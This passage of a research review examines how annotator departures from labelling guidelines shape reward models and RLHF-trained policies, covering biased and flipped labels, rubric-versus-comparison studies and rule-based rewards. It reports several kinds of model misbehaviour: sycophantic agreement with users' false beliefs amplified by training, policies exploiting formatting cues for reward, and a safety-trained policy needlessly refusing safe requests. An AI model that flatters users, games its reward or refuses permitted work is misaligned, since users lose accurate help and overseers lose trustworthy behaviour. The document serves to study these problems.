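At most a few hundred biased pairs were enough to create a strong preference. The researchers had removed thousands of unbiased comparisons about formatting, so the added pairs were the reward model's only direct evidence about lists or bold text, and they all favored the same formatting. The experiment therefore shows that a few consistent labels can set the score for a feature that is otherwise rare in the data, not that mislabeling 1% of the data can corrupt any criterion. A guideline's unusual cases, such as a particular kind of medical request, may be vulnerable for the same reason.

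Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tested gender stereotyping in job recommendations. A model had to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers varied only the person's name and pronouns. They flipped each preference label that went against the gender stereotype with probability q, trained reward models on the resulting labels, and used those models to select answers for training a policy.

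With standard neural reward models, raising q substantially increased the share of job recommendations that matched the stereotype. It also made film recommendations more stereotyped, even though the training included no film comparisons. The effect appeared for all three policies tested. This is strong evidence that a consistent departure from the guideline can spread to subjects where annotators never made it.

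Gaebler and colleagues also trained reward models that could use only an answer's scores on 89 fixed criteria. One criterion covered whether the answer treated people differently because of their demographic group, but none recorded which group benefited. Policies trained with these reward models changed little as q rose. Both kinds of reward model learned from the same biased labels, so the difference came from what each could represent.

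A reward model restricted to certain features can still learn a bias that one of them describes. In another part of the study, Google's Gemma model ranked answers under the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. Even so, the reward model fitted to Gemma's rankings gave sycophancy a positive weight. With rankings from two other models, the weight was near zero or negative. These labels came from language models, not people, but this is one of the few direct demonstrations that a reward model can learn a departure from a written text.

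### How training the policy enlarges a small bias

A slight bias in the reward model can become a large one in the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why by looking at the ideal result of training. If training maximises the score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best possible policy is

new probability of answer y ∝ old probability of y × e^(β r(y))

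where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If agreeing answers score d points higher than correcting ones and the scores are otherwise equal, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(βd).

The exponent can turn a small score difference into a large difference in how often the model gives each kind of answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives a hypothetical example in which something shared by the annotators shifts their choices on a pair from 50% to 53%, which adds 0.12 points to the score difference. Suppose the starting model writes the favoured kind of answer half the time. With β at 10, the odds rise by a factor of e^1.2, or 3.3, and the favoured kind makes up 77% of answers. With β at 100, it makes up nearly all of them. Real training usually stops well short of this theoretical optimum, and nobody has measured how large such shifts are in commercial labelling.

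The effect of training also depends on the starting model, because there is little to amplify if that model almost never agrees with false beliefs. Strong optimisation depends more on the highest-scoring answers than on averages, so a few flattering answers with very high scores can increase flattery even if flattering answers score worse on average.

Shapira and colleagues then ask which labels lead a reward model to give agreement a higher average score than correction. The average depends on the log-odds of each choice, so counting how often annotators prefer agreement isn't enough. Suppose four pairings are equally common, and the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in three of them but 5% in the fourth. The log-odds are about +0.4 in each of the first three and −2.9 in the fourth, which average to −0.4. The reward model would favour correction overall, even though annotators favoured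 agreement in three of the four pairings.

To test the theory, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a previous answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that were factually accurate, and scored them with public reward models. The answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

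They also tried best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Increasing N made the chosen answers more sycophantic on prompts where the scores favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. Optimisation therefore strengthens whichever tendency is in the scores, whether or not it was intended. The experiment supports the link from scores to behaviour, but the researchers traced the scores back to annotators' labels only in theory.

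Formatting is especially easy for a policy to exploit because adding bold text is simpler than improving the content. In the earlier example with weights of 1 and 0.5, two extra units of style raise the score as much as one unit of quality under the guideline, so a policy that can easily add style will do that first.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues trained policies with their reward models using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of its own answers that the reward model has ranked. All the resulting policies used more bold text and lists than the starting model, and the increase depended on which format the reward model favoured. Even the reward model without added bias made formatting more common, so deleting formatted answers from its training data hadn't fully prevented the increase.

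The bias grew further when the policy kept generating new answers for the reward model to rank. One round of this on 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as ordinary DPO on 60,000, and later rounds added more. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also scores new answers throughout training, produced more formatting than ordinary DPO.

Optimisation can also hide the damage done by flipped labels. Wu had each reward model trained on partly flipped labels choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the choices with the reward model trained on the original labels. Choosing from more answers helped less when more labels had been flipped, and did not help at all when half had been. Yet the scores each model gave its own choices kept rising with the number of answers, because the highest of 64 scores tends to exceed the highest of two. A rising reward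 during training is therefore not evidence that the labels were sound.

### When the reward model rejects the human choice

Reward models don't reproduce every label they learn from. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied an open reward model from OpenAssistant that was trained on HH-RLHF and three other datasets. In 26% of the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF, the model gave the higher score to the answer that annotators had rejected.

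The researchers also used GPT-4 Turbo to judge which answers were helpful and harmless. The table groups the pairs by whether each version of the reward model matched the human choice.

| Match with the human choice | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 48% | 86% |
| Only the later version | 26% | 74% |
| Only the earlier version | 8% | 47% |
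| Neither version | 18% | 34% |

When neither version of the reward model matched the human choice, GPT-4 Turbo usually disagreed with the annotator too. The reward model may have learned the plain meaning of "helpful" and "harmless" from the bulk of the data and applied it where individual annotators hadn't. Its scores offer some support for this. Before training on HH-RLHF, it scored a harmless answer 0.85 points lower than a harmful one; afterward, it scored the harmless answer 2.09 points higher. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81, so these labels didn't simply teach it to reward style.

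Random error could produce much the same pattern. Suppose the labels are right 80% of the time, the reward model is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. The model and the labels will disagree on 29% of pairs, and the model will be right in 59% of those disagreements. Averaging over many labels is enough to produce this result, even if the model hasn't learned the criteria especially well.

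The models may also agree because they share biases. Revel and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model have similar internal representations of these qualities, perhaps because their training data overlaps. The last row also includes only pairs on which two related reward models had already rejected the label, so it isn't surprising that a third language model often rejected it too.

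GPT-4 Turbo labeled 73% of all pairs as showing no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness, so the agreement rates apply only to the other 27%. The researchers checked pairs by hand and confirmed that the two answers were often indistinguishable. On such pairs, a tiny difference in score determines whether the reward model matches the label. The reward model was also small, at 435 million parameters, and a larger one might have fitted more of the labels, both right and wrong.

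The disagreement could also come from HH-RLHF's two sets of instructions, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. An annotator judging harmlessness might correctly choose a refusal over a detailed answer. A reward model that blends both standards could favour the detailed answer, and so could GPT-4 Turbo, which wasn't told which standard the annotator was using. All three judgements could then be reasonable, and the disagreement would be weak evidence that the label departed from the guideline.

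The study is better evidence that reward models can correct scattered errors than that they can correct shared ones. If most annotators have the same habit, a reward model that learns it will agree with their labels, so those pairs won't be among the 26% where the model and the annotators disagreed. The reward model was also somewhat sensitive to tone. When Revel and colleagues reworded a random 1% of the pairs while trying to preserve their meaning, its match with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%, and only changes in how positive the answers sounded significantly predicted new mismatches. Determining whether the model or the annotator was right in the original disagreements would require a blind audit using the instructions the annotator had for each pair.

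## When the guideline is right and when the annotator is

A departure from a guideline is an error only when the guideline sets the better standard. A blind audit can show whether a label follows the guideline, but not whether the guideline is good. If a guideline favours the worse of two answers, an annotator who departs from it has picked the better one, and changing that label to match the guideline makes the training data worse.

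### The case for the guideline

The people who set a guideline decide how a model should behave and, unlike annotators, have to answer for the results. A few dozen contractors have no special right to decide by their own taste how a model talks to millions of people about politics or suicide. When they override a rule, they usually leave no record of it, whereas anyone who dislikes a written rule can point to it and argue for a change. OpenAI makes this argument for its Model Spec, which it calls a public reference point that outsiders can criticise and help improve.

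Guideline writers can also consider effects that no single comparison reveals. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey in which this mattered. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, on topics where the best behaviour is a matter of opinion. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

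OpenAI adopted some of the changes these gaps suggested, deferred others and rejected the rest. It did not simply follow the majority, partly because participants had judged each answer in isolation. Someone ranking an erotic story may not think about children using the same product, and someone ranking a political message can't see that a permissive rule might allow manipulation on a massive scale.

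Participants gave their own preferences and weren't asked to apply the spec, so the 80% doesn't measure how often annotators depart from it. The figure also depends on how GPT-5 Thinking interpreted the spec, which OpenAI calls underspecified. The model's earlier training on human preferences may have made its rankings closer to the participants' views.

The argument from accountability is weaker for annotator guidelines than for the Model Spec, because outsiders rarely get to see the guidelines.

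### The case for the annotator

Annotators can see the answers they are judging, while guideline writers have to decide in advance which qualities will matter. Some qualities are hard to list that way. A lawyer may recognise a persuasive brief when reading it but be unable to say beforehand what would make it persuasive.

People may not know their own standards until they start grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed nine programmers grading a language model's outputs against criteria they had chosen themselves. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." When the task was to extract names from tweets, two others at first rejected any output with an entry that wasn't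 a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns.

Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and they doubt that more time would end it, because the criteria depended on the outputs. If they are right, some labels that look like departures follow a better standard than the written one. Drift can also make labels worse. One participant twice gave a bad grade to stay consistent with earlier grades, not because the output seemed bad.

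But the two participants in the proper-noun example may instead have lowered their standard to what the model could do. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises a similar doubt. Its participants were more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability after seeing outputs, and the paper leaves open how much this was a real change of standard and how much it was a reaction to those particular outputs. Formatting is one of the cues that most easily sway annotators, so a new criterion about it deserves some suspicion.

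There is also a mathematical argument against fixed lists, though it mostly counts against using one list for very different tasks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, cites a proof by Gupta and colleagues that for any finite list of criteria, there is some true standard of quality that the list fails to predict at all. The proof is a weaker objection to a company's list, because it covers every possible standard and the company writes its list with a particular one in mind.

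### Thirty legal tasks

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches directly in *JudgmentBench*. They recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience and used 30 tasks typical of large law firms, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour. The tasks and rubrics came from the legal AI company Harvey. Legal experts had written the rubrics, which had 2 to 26 criteria each, and other experts had reviewed them.

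There is no answer key for which of two legal memos is better, so the researchers tried to control the quality differences themselves. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance. For each task, a lawyer received one answer at each level and either scored all three with the rubric or chose the better answer in each pair. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

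| Measure | Direct comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgments that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rank correlation for a task is 1 if the three levels are in the intended order, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 if the order is reversed. Comparison did much better on this measure, but its advantage is much smaller in the second row, where guessing would give 50%.

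The two rows differ because the rank correlation pools all the lawyers who judged a task, about 17 for each pair of levels. If each comparison is right 67% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time, so pooling can turn fairly weak individual judgments into an almost perfect order. The pooled result is relevant to training because a reward model also pools many labels, but the second row better reflects how well one lawyer judged one pair.

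Pooling helped the rubrics much less. Two answers from different levels received the same number of points on any given criterion about three-quarters of the time, so most criteria didn't separate them. As a result, the ratings and the rankings disagreed in at least 12 of the 30 tasks. Average rubric scores put the excellent answers above the intermediate ones in 17 tasks, while the comparisons did so in 29.

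One possible reason is that people distinguish between two things more reliably than they assign a value to one, as the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed in 1927. A lawyer scoring a single memo has to decide how thorough a memo needs to be, but a lawyer comparing two only has to see which is more thorough.

### Did the test favour comparison?

The higher-quality answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so a lawyer who always chose the longer answer would have recovered the intended order almost perfectly. Excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones.

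To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers return for 300 more comparisons. The excellent answer stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the weaker answer to be longer than it. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Suppose that being longer helps an answer by L percentage points, being shorter hurts it by the same amount, and all other differences contribute Q:

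70.3 = 50 + Q + L

43.7 = 50 + Q − L

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about 66% of the excellent answers' original advantage over guessing was associated with length. Between answers of equal length, the excellent one would win about 57% of the time, not far above the rubrics' 54.2% in the main study. That comparison is rough because the follow-up used only some of the lawyers and pairs, and length may have raised the rubric scores too. The estimate for Q is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 13.2 points.

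Some of the length effect may not be bias, because rewriting the weaker answer at greater length may have improved it. In the original comparisons, a bigger gap in length didn't clearly help the longer answer, which won 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest.

The intended order may not be correct, because it reflects what Claude was told to write, not how good the result was. The researchers kept the differences subtle to avoid making comparison too easy, and GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one only 69 times out of 100. When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, the points that answers earned rose across the three levels, from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3, but deductions for faults such as hallucinations and irrelevant material also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0. The net scores were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. If those deductions were fair, the "excellent" answers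 weren't better overall, and it was correct for the rubric scores not to rank them first. This can't explain the lawyers' results, though, because removing the deductions from their scores made little difference.

These rubrics also seem poorly matched to the test. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the items concerned one of the six qualities the researchers varied, but most of those items were about completeness. A rubric that mainly checks whether a memo covers each relevant point will barely measure nuance or depth. Other rubrics might have done better.

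Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience favoured the higher level in only 55.7% of comparisons, against 74.3% for those with four to seven years. Comparison's advantage over the rubrics was 5 points for the senior group and 19 for the less experienced one. The groups were small, but these results count against the idea that comparison captures expertise lawyers can't put into words, because the most senior lawyers should then have gained the most from it. Either the easier format and surface cues explain much of comparison's advantage, or senior lawyers had standards that the intended order didn't reflect.

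All eight LLM graders also recovered the intended order better by comparing answers than by using the rubrics, so lawyers' impatience with long rubrics probably doesn't fully explain the result. But the graders used the same rubrics as the lawyers and saw the same differences in length. The study is good evidence that comparison can quickly pick up differences that a rubric misses, but weak evidence that the lawyers' preferences were a better standard than a well-designed rubric would have been.

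### What lay raters miss

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem, a written criterion that described something most raters struggled to see. They had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice. It replied to each post three times, once with no persona, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist.

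With a clinical psychologist, they developed a rubric that separates soothing the user, offering another way to see the situation, and endorsing the user's account of what happened and who is to blame. Suppose someone writes that their sister hasn't replied to a message because she has never cared about them. A reply can acknowledge that the silence hurts without agreeing that the sister doesn't care. Both personas soothed more than the default. The friend also endorsed more and offered fewer new perspectives, while the therapist did the reverse.

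The researchers then gave 94 US adults a simplified version of the rubric and had them rate 90 of the replies. Two clinically trained annotators rated 60 of the same replies. Both experts found some form of endorsement in 30 instances, and the majority of lay raters spotted 18 of them, or 60%. Lay raters found the three personas about equally helpful, with averages of 2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4.

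Lay raters had the criterion in writing and were looking for it, so a gap in the rubric doesn't explain why they missed so many instances. A company that asked them only which reply was better would presumably learn even less about endorsement. But the criterion was also hard for the experts, whose chance-corrected agreement on it was only 0.40. With 30 instances, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

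The equal helpfulness ratings are weaker evidence of a blind spot. Across the full set of replies, the friend endorsed the user's explanation of events only 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did, so the two replies in many pairs may not have differed in this respect. Comparing the ratings of replies with and without endorsement would test for a blind spot more directly.

The study also doesn't show that the clinical standard is better for users. Chi and colleagues didn't measure what happened to people who received such replies, and they accept that agreement is sometimes appropriate, for instance when someone really has been treated unfairly. A company would be right to overrule lay preferences on this point if endorsement tends to prolong distress, but otherwise those preferences may be the better guide.

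Annotators' unaided judgment deserves more weight when they are judging work in their own field, as the lawyers were, than when they face a distinction that even trained people found difficult, as the lay raters did.

### Following a bad rubric

Even if annotators follow a guideline perfectly, their labels can only be as good as the guideline. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 difficult pairs of answers from existing datasets, favouring pairs in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. For each prompt, two experts independently wrote short yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists.

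In a small study, two people judged 100 of these pairs, once with the human-written rubrics and once with rubrics written by Google's Gemini. The table shows how often they and Gemini matched the reference labels.

| Who judged | Human-written rubric | Gemini-written rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

The same people did far better with one set of rubrics than with the other, so the rubrics must account for most of the difference. With 100 pairs, the 61% figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, much smaller than the 31-point gap. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, because the researchers chose these pairs to mislead anyone who judges by appearance.

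Some of the model-written rubrics rewarded the wrong answer. One user asked for code to convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB in "all the cases", which isn't feasible. The human rubric required the answer to state this and say which cases it covered. The model-written rubric required particular programming tools that the user hadn't mentioned, as well as complete coverage, so it favoured an answer that falsely claimed to handle every case.

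The effect was worst on safety. Gemini matched the reference label on only 25% to 29% of safety pairs when it used rubrics it had written itself, compared with about 90% when it used human rubrics. Guessing would give 50%. The model-written rubrics tended to check whether an answer did what the user asked, even when the right response was to refuse. An annotator who followed them carefully would have produced systematically unsafe labels, and would probably have done better using common sense instead.

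The human study can't confirm this, because it had no round without a rubric. Some evidence comes from language models. Chen, Han and colleagues report a result by Shen and colleagues in which GPT-4o's accuracy on a test for LLM graders fell from 55.6% with no rubric to 42.9% with carelessly generated rubrics.

Human-written rubrics can also be debatable. Another prompt asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric favours an answer that asks for the rate and rejects one that assumes 3% and does the sum. Many users might prefer a provisional figure with the assumption clearly stated. Anthropic's crowdworkers likewise tended to prefer direct advice to a clarifying question. An annotator who chose the calculation would depart from the rubric but would not obviously be wrong.

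### Telling a bad guideline from a bad label

A company can start by asking the people who wrote the guideline, separately for each pair in a sample, which answer the guideline favours and which answer they want the model to give. They should answer without seeing the annotators' labels.

| Answer the guideline favours | Answer the authors want | Annotator's choice | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
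| A | A | B | The label |
| A | B | B | The guideline |
| A | B | A | The guideline, although the label follows it |
| The authors can't agree | Either | Either | The guideline is unclear |

An audit that examines only departures will miss the cases in the third row, because in those cases the annotator followed the guideline. The sample therefore has to include pairs on which the label and the guideline agree.

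Cases in the first row need a further check, because the authors may have overlooked something the annotator saw. If the annotator's reason changes their minds, the guideline is at fault rather than the annotator.

When many annotators depart from the guideline in the same way, they may share a good reason or a bias. Changing the suspected cue, as the rewritten legal answers did for length, helps show which it is. If annotators still prefer the same answer, they are probably responding to something else, which the guideline may have missed.

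Another test is to keep the annotators and the pairs the same and change the instructions, as Zhang, Zhou and colleagues did. The test should include a round with no guideline. If annotators agree with independent experts more often without the guideline than with it, the guideline is making their judgments worse. The experts must not have based their verdicts on that guideline, or the test would be circular.

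A rubric's total score can also hide a problem that the scores on individual criteria show. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) analysed a 100-point rubric that three Korean language and literature students helped develop and then used to score 30 essays. Essays by language models averaged 71.79 points and essays by school students 53.44. Two of the 16 criteria, correct spelling and suitable register, accounted for 44.7% of the gap. School students scored higher on original content and natural Korean phrasing, though the three raters agreed poorly on both.

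The readers agreed well on the total, so careless scoring doesn't explain the result. The rubric gave half its points to expression, whereas the national framework it drew on gives expression 10 points out of 45. The study used only six student essays, and its readers were also guessing who had written each one, so it provides little evidence of how well students and models write. It does illustrate a way to check a rubric, which is to work out how many points each criterion contributes to the gap between two sets of answers and ask whether the rubric's writers meant those criteria to decide it.

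When annotators' interpretation of a criterion drifts, the company can have them regrade some early items under the new interpretation, then apply it to answers from a different model. If the new interpretation is a real improvement, it should still make sense for those answers, but if it only accommodates the first model's habits, it will probably look arbitrary.

Outcomes are the most independent check where they exist. If a guideline favours code that crashes over code that works, there is no need to debate its wording. Many outcomes are less informative than whether code runs. Yang and colleagues point out that a strong legal brief can lose because the facts are against the client, so a rubric that predicts court victories might be measuring the strength of the case instead of the quality of the writing.

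## How departures are corrected

A company can correct departures by changing how annotators work, rewriting the guideline, combining labels more carefully, or adjusting the reward that the policy trains on. Better training and clearer guidelines prevent bad labels, while changes to the reward limit the harm from labels the company already has. Most of these remedies work much better on random error than on systematic departures, and some can make systematic departures worse.

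### Screening, training and review

*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* gives one of the more detailed recent accounts of annotator training. It describes GAMUT, a Meta benchmark that tests whether answers include all the facts they should. Annotators working on the questions read a guideline with worked examples, then had to score 95% on test jobs with known answers before starting live work. Those working on the rubrics had to score 90% on a quiz about the guideline before they practised and attended training sessions. Reviewers audited 10% of each group's finished jobs and sent back comments.

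These annotators weren't producing preference labels, and Meta didn't measure how much each step helped, but simple arithmetic shows some of the limits. The quiz had ten two-part items. If an item counts only when both parts are right, someone who gets 80% of items right still has a 38% chance of scoring at least nine out of ten. The audits can also miss departures. Suppose an annotator finishes 100 jobs and reviewers check ten. If 20% of the jobs depart from the guideline, the audit has about a 90% chance of finding at least one departure, but if 5% do, the chance is only about 42%. Auditing a tenth of the work can identify a poor annotator, but it leaves most individual mistakes in the data.

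The best evidence that supervision helps is still OpenAI's work on summaries, where annotators agreed with researchers much more often after the team began to screen, train and talk to them. The team made these changes at the same time, so nobody knows which mattered most. Screening may have mattered least, since in InstructGPT, unscreened annotators agreed with each other at least as often as screened ones did.

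Feedback teaches annotators to match whoever gives it. If reviewers themselves favour long answers, training will make that preference more uniform among annotators and harder to notice. It helps if annotators can also give feedback to the researchers. Questions at the GAMUT training sessions led the researchers to clarify their guidelines, which auditing against the old text would not have done.

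### Revising the guideline

When many annotators make the same mistake, it may be easier to rewrite the rule than to retrain everyone. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* tested a systematic way to do this, with language models as the annotators. The models marked the names of diseases and other biomedical terms in research abstracts. After each round of ten abstracts, a model compared the results with reference labels and identified the most common kind of disagreement. To prevent it, the model added one if-then rule with an explicit exception to the guideline. The researchers kept a revision only if agreement with the reference labels rose.

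In one round, the most common mistake was overlooking conditions in a list, as in "patients with anemia, lymphadenopathy, rash". A new rule cut these misses from seven to one. It also fixed five mistakes of another kind but introduced some false positives.

On 100 other abstracts, revision raised F1 by only 0.01 to 0.03. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of correct terms that the model found with the share of its marks that were correct. Giving the models the original guideline had raised F1 by 0.02 to 0.27, so having a detailed guideline generally mattered much more than revising it. A company with thousands of disputed comparisons could probably find more to fix than can be found in ten abstracts. But human annotators may not read or remember a revision, and it doesn't correct labels they have already given. The method also assumes that the reference labels are right, so any bias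 in them will be carried into the guideline.

A guideline can also ask annotators which features made an answer better. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) train the reward model on the preference for each feature as well as on the overall choice. They also treat any feature the annotator didn't mention as irrelevant, so they create new pairs in which the two options swap that feature but the label stays the same.

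Suppose an annotator prefers answer A, which is more accurate, longer and better formatted than B, and says they chose it for its accuracy. The method adds three pairs, one with the lengths swapped, one with the formatting swapped, and one with both swapped. A is labelled as the preferred answer in all four pairs. Length and formatting each favour A in two pairs and B in the other two, so the labels give the reward model no signal to reward either.

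Peng and colleagues tested this on choices between mushrooms and between flights, where each option is a short list of features. The reward model needed fewer comparisons to become accurate, and the extra questions didn't significantly increase people's effort. Model answers are harder, because changing an answer's length means rewriting it, which may also change its accuracy.

The method also relies on annotators reporting their reasons honestly and accurately, and policy-capturing studies give grounds to doubt that they do. If an annotator picks a less accurate answer because it is longer, then cites accuracy, the method turns one wrong label into four. A safer use is to check each reason against the guideline and send the label for review if the guideline rules that reason out.

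### Majority votes and models of reliability

Many projects collect several labels for each pair and take the majority. Suppose three annotators each depart from the guideline on 30% of pairs. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

The vote therefore lowers the departure rate from 30% to about 22%. If the annotators always make the same mistakes, it stays at 30%.

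Real annotators are probably somewhere in between. Suppose 40% of pairs are misleading, for instance because the worse answer is longer, and annotators get these wrong 60% of the time but the other pairs only 10% of the time. Each annotator still departs from the guidelines on 30% of pairs.

| Annotators voting | Independent errors | Same errors | Some misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
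| 3 | 22% | 30% | 28% |
| 9 | 10% | 30% | 29% |
| Very many | 0% | 30% | 40% |

In the last column, a small panel does slightly better than a single annotator, but a very large one does worse. Voting reinforces the choice most annotators tend to make on each pair, which is the wrong one on misleading pairs. OpenAI's 2020 annotators, who had unusually close training, were nearer to the independent case.

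A majority vote gives careful and careless annotators equal weight. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each annotator's reliability from the labels themselves. It starts with roughly the majority verdicts and measures how often each annotator matches them. It then recalculates the verdicts, giving more weight to the reliable annotators, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. In the simplest case, an annotator who is right with probability p gets a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)).

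Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others 60%. Their weights are 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the best annotator overrules the other two even when they agree. The combined labels are right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for an unweighted majority vote.

The Dawid–Skene method does not use the guideline, so it measures reliability by consensus. If most annotators choose answers by length, it will rate them as reliable and give little weight to the one who follows the guideline. The company can prevent this by including pairs with reference labels and fixing those labels in advance.

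How the company records the labels also matters. If it records only whether the annotator chose the first or second answer, a preference for length looks like random error, because the longer answer comes first about half the time. If it records whether the annotator chose the longer or shorter answer, the method can estimate one error rate for when the longer answer is better and another for when the shorter one is. If an annotator chooses the longer answer 95% of the time when it is better and 40% of the time when it is worse, a vote for the longer answer is weak evidence, because it is only 2.4 times as likely when that answer is better as when it is worse. A vote for the shorter answer is stronger evidence. It is 12 times as likely when that answer is better, because the annotator rarely chooses the shorter answer when it is worse.

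### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

A company can also put its rules directly into the reward, so they count even if the preference labels don't reflect them. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2024 for requests about erotic content, hate speech, crime and self-harm. Their rules divided requests into those the model should answer, those it should refuse briefly, and those that needed a sympathetic refusal, such as a request from someone thinking about suicide.

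The method has four steps:

1. The researchers broke the rules down into 21 yes-or-no statements about an answer, which they call propositions. Examples are "contains a short apology" and "uses judgmental language".
2. An LLM grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true of a given answer.
3. Written rules specify which combinations are ideal, acceptable or unacceptable for each type of request. A brief refusal should contain an apology and a statement that the model can't help, with no judgmental language.
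4. A weighted sum of these probabilities is added to the ordinary reward model's score while the policy trains.

If φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the grader's probabilities, including those for the combinations, then

total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

To find the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the model should refuse, these were one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with forbidden content. For each better and worse answer to a prompt, the training loss was

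max(0, 1 + total reward of worse answer − total reward of better answer)

The loss reaches zero once the better answer's total score is at least one point higher than the worse answer's. For example, if the ordinary reward model gives bomb-making instructions 1.5 and a refusal 1.0, the rules have to add at least 1.5 points more to the refusal than to the instructions. There are so few weights that fitting them takes minutes on a laptop.

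For this method, people labelled only 518 answers, and the researchers used those labelled answers to refine the grader's prompts. The largest grader judged 94% of propositions correctly on average, compared with 75%, 68% and 44% for three smaller ones. Even the largest was much more accurate at judging whether an answer contained threats (99.6%) than whether it fully met the request (83%).

The researchers then compared three policies by judging their answers without knowing which policy produced each one. F1 combines the two percentages in each row.

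| Training | No forbidden content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness labels and human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness labels and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The policy trained with rule-based rewards had a higher F1 than the one trained on human safety labels (97.1 against 91.7), but that doesn't mean it was safer. The human-label policy produced no forbidden content in this test, though it refused about 15% of safe requests. On another set of unsafe prompts, about 4% of the rule-based policy's answers contained forbidden content, compared with 0.2% for the human-label policy. F1 treats refusing a safe request and producing forbidden content as equally bad, but a company worried about serious harm might not. The policy with no safety labels also had a higher F1 than the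 human-label policy.

### What went wrong with the human labels

The first human baseline, a policy that Mu and colleagues trained on the human safety labels, did even worse and refused every safe request in their test. The annotators had detailed guidelines and months of experience with similar prompts, and their individual labels didn't cause the refusals.

The problem was in the answers annotators compared. The instructions required them to collect varied answers to each prompt but didn't specify how often the answers to a safe prompt should include a refusal. Only a third of the safe prompts had a bad refusal among their answers. The data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, so the reward model scored refusing a safe request almost as highly as answering it. The safety data made up 1% of the reward model's training data, but this was enough to make the policy worse.

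To fix this, the researchers replaced one of the weaker answers to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The human baseline that scored 91.7 already included this fix. The result therefore compares two ways of building a reward, and it can't show that the LLM grader followed the guideline more faithfully than the annotators did. A better mix of answers might have raised the baseline's score further.

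Rule-based rewards avoid the problem because they penalise each needless refusal the policy produces. They can also correct a reward model already trained on flawed data. When the researchers added them to the reward model trained on human safety labels, needless refusals by a smaller policy fell by 16 percentage points.

### Rubrics as rewards in 2025 and 2026

Mu and colleagues used the method in cases where the rules are explicit and easy to check, and warned that it would be harder to apply to something like the quality of an essay. Later work has extended the method by letting the criteria vary.

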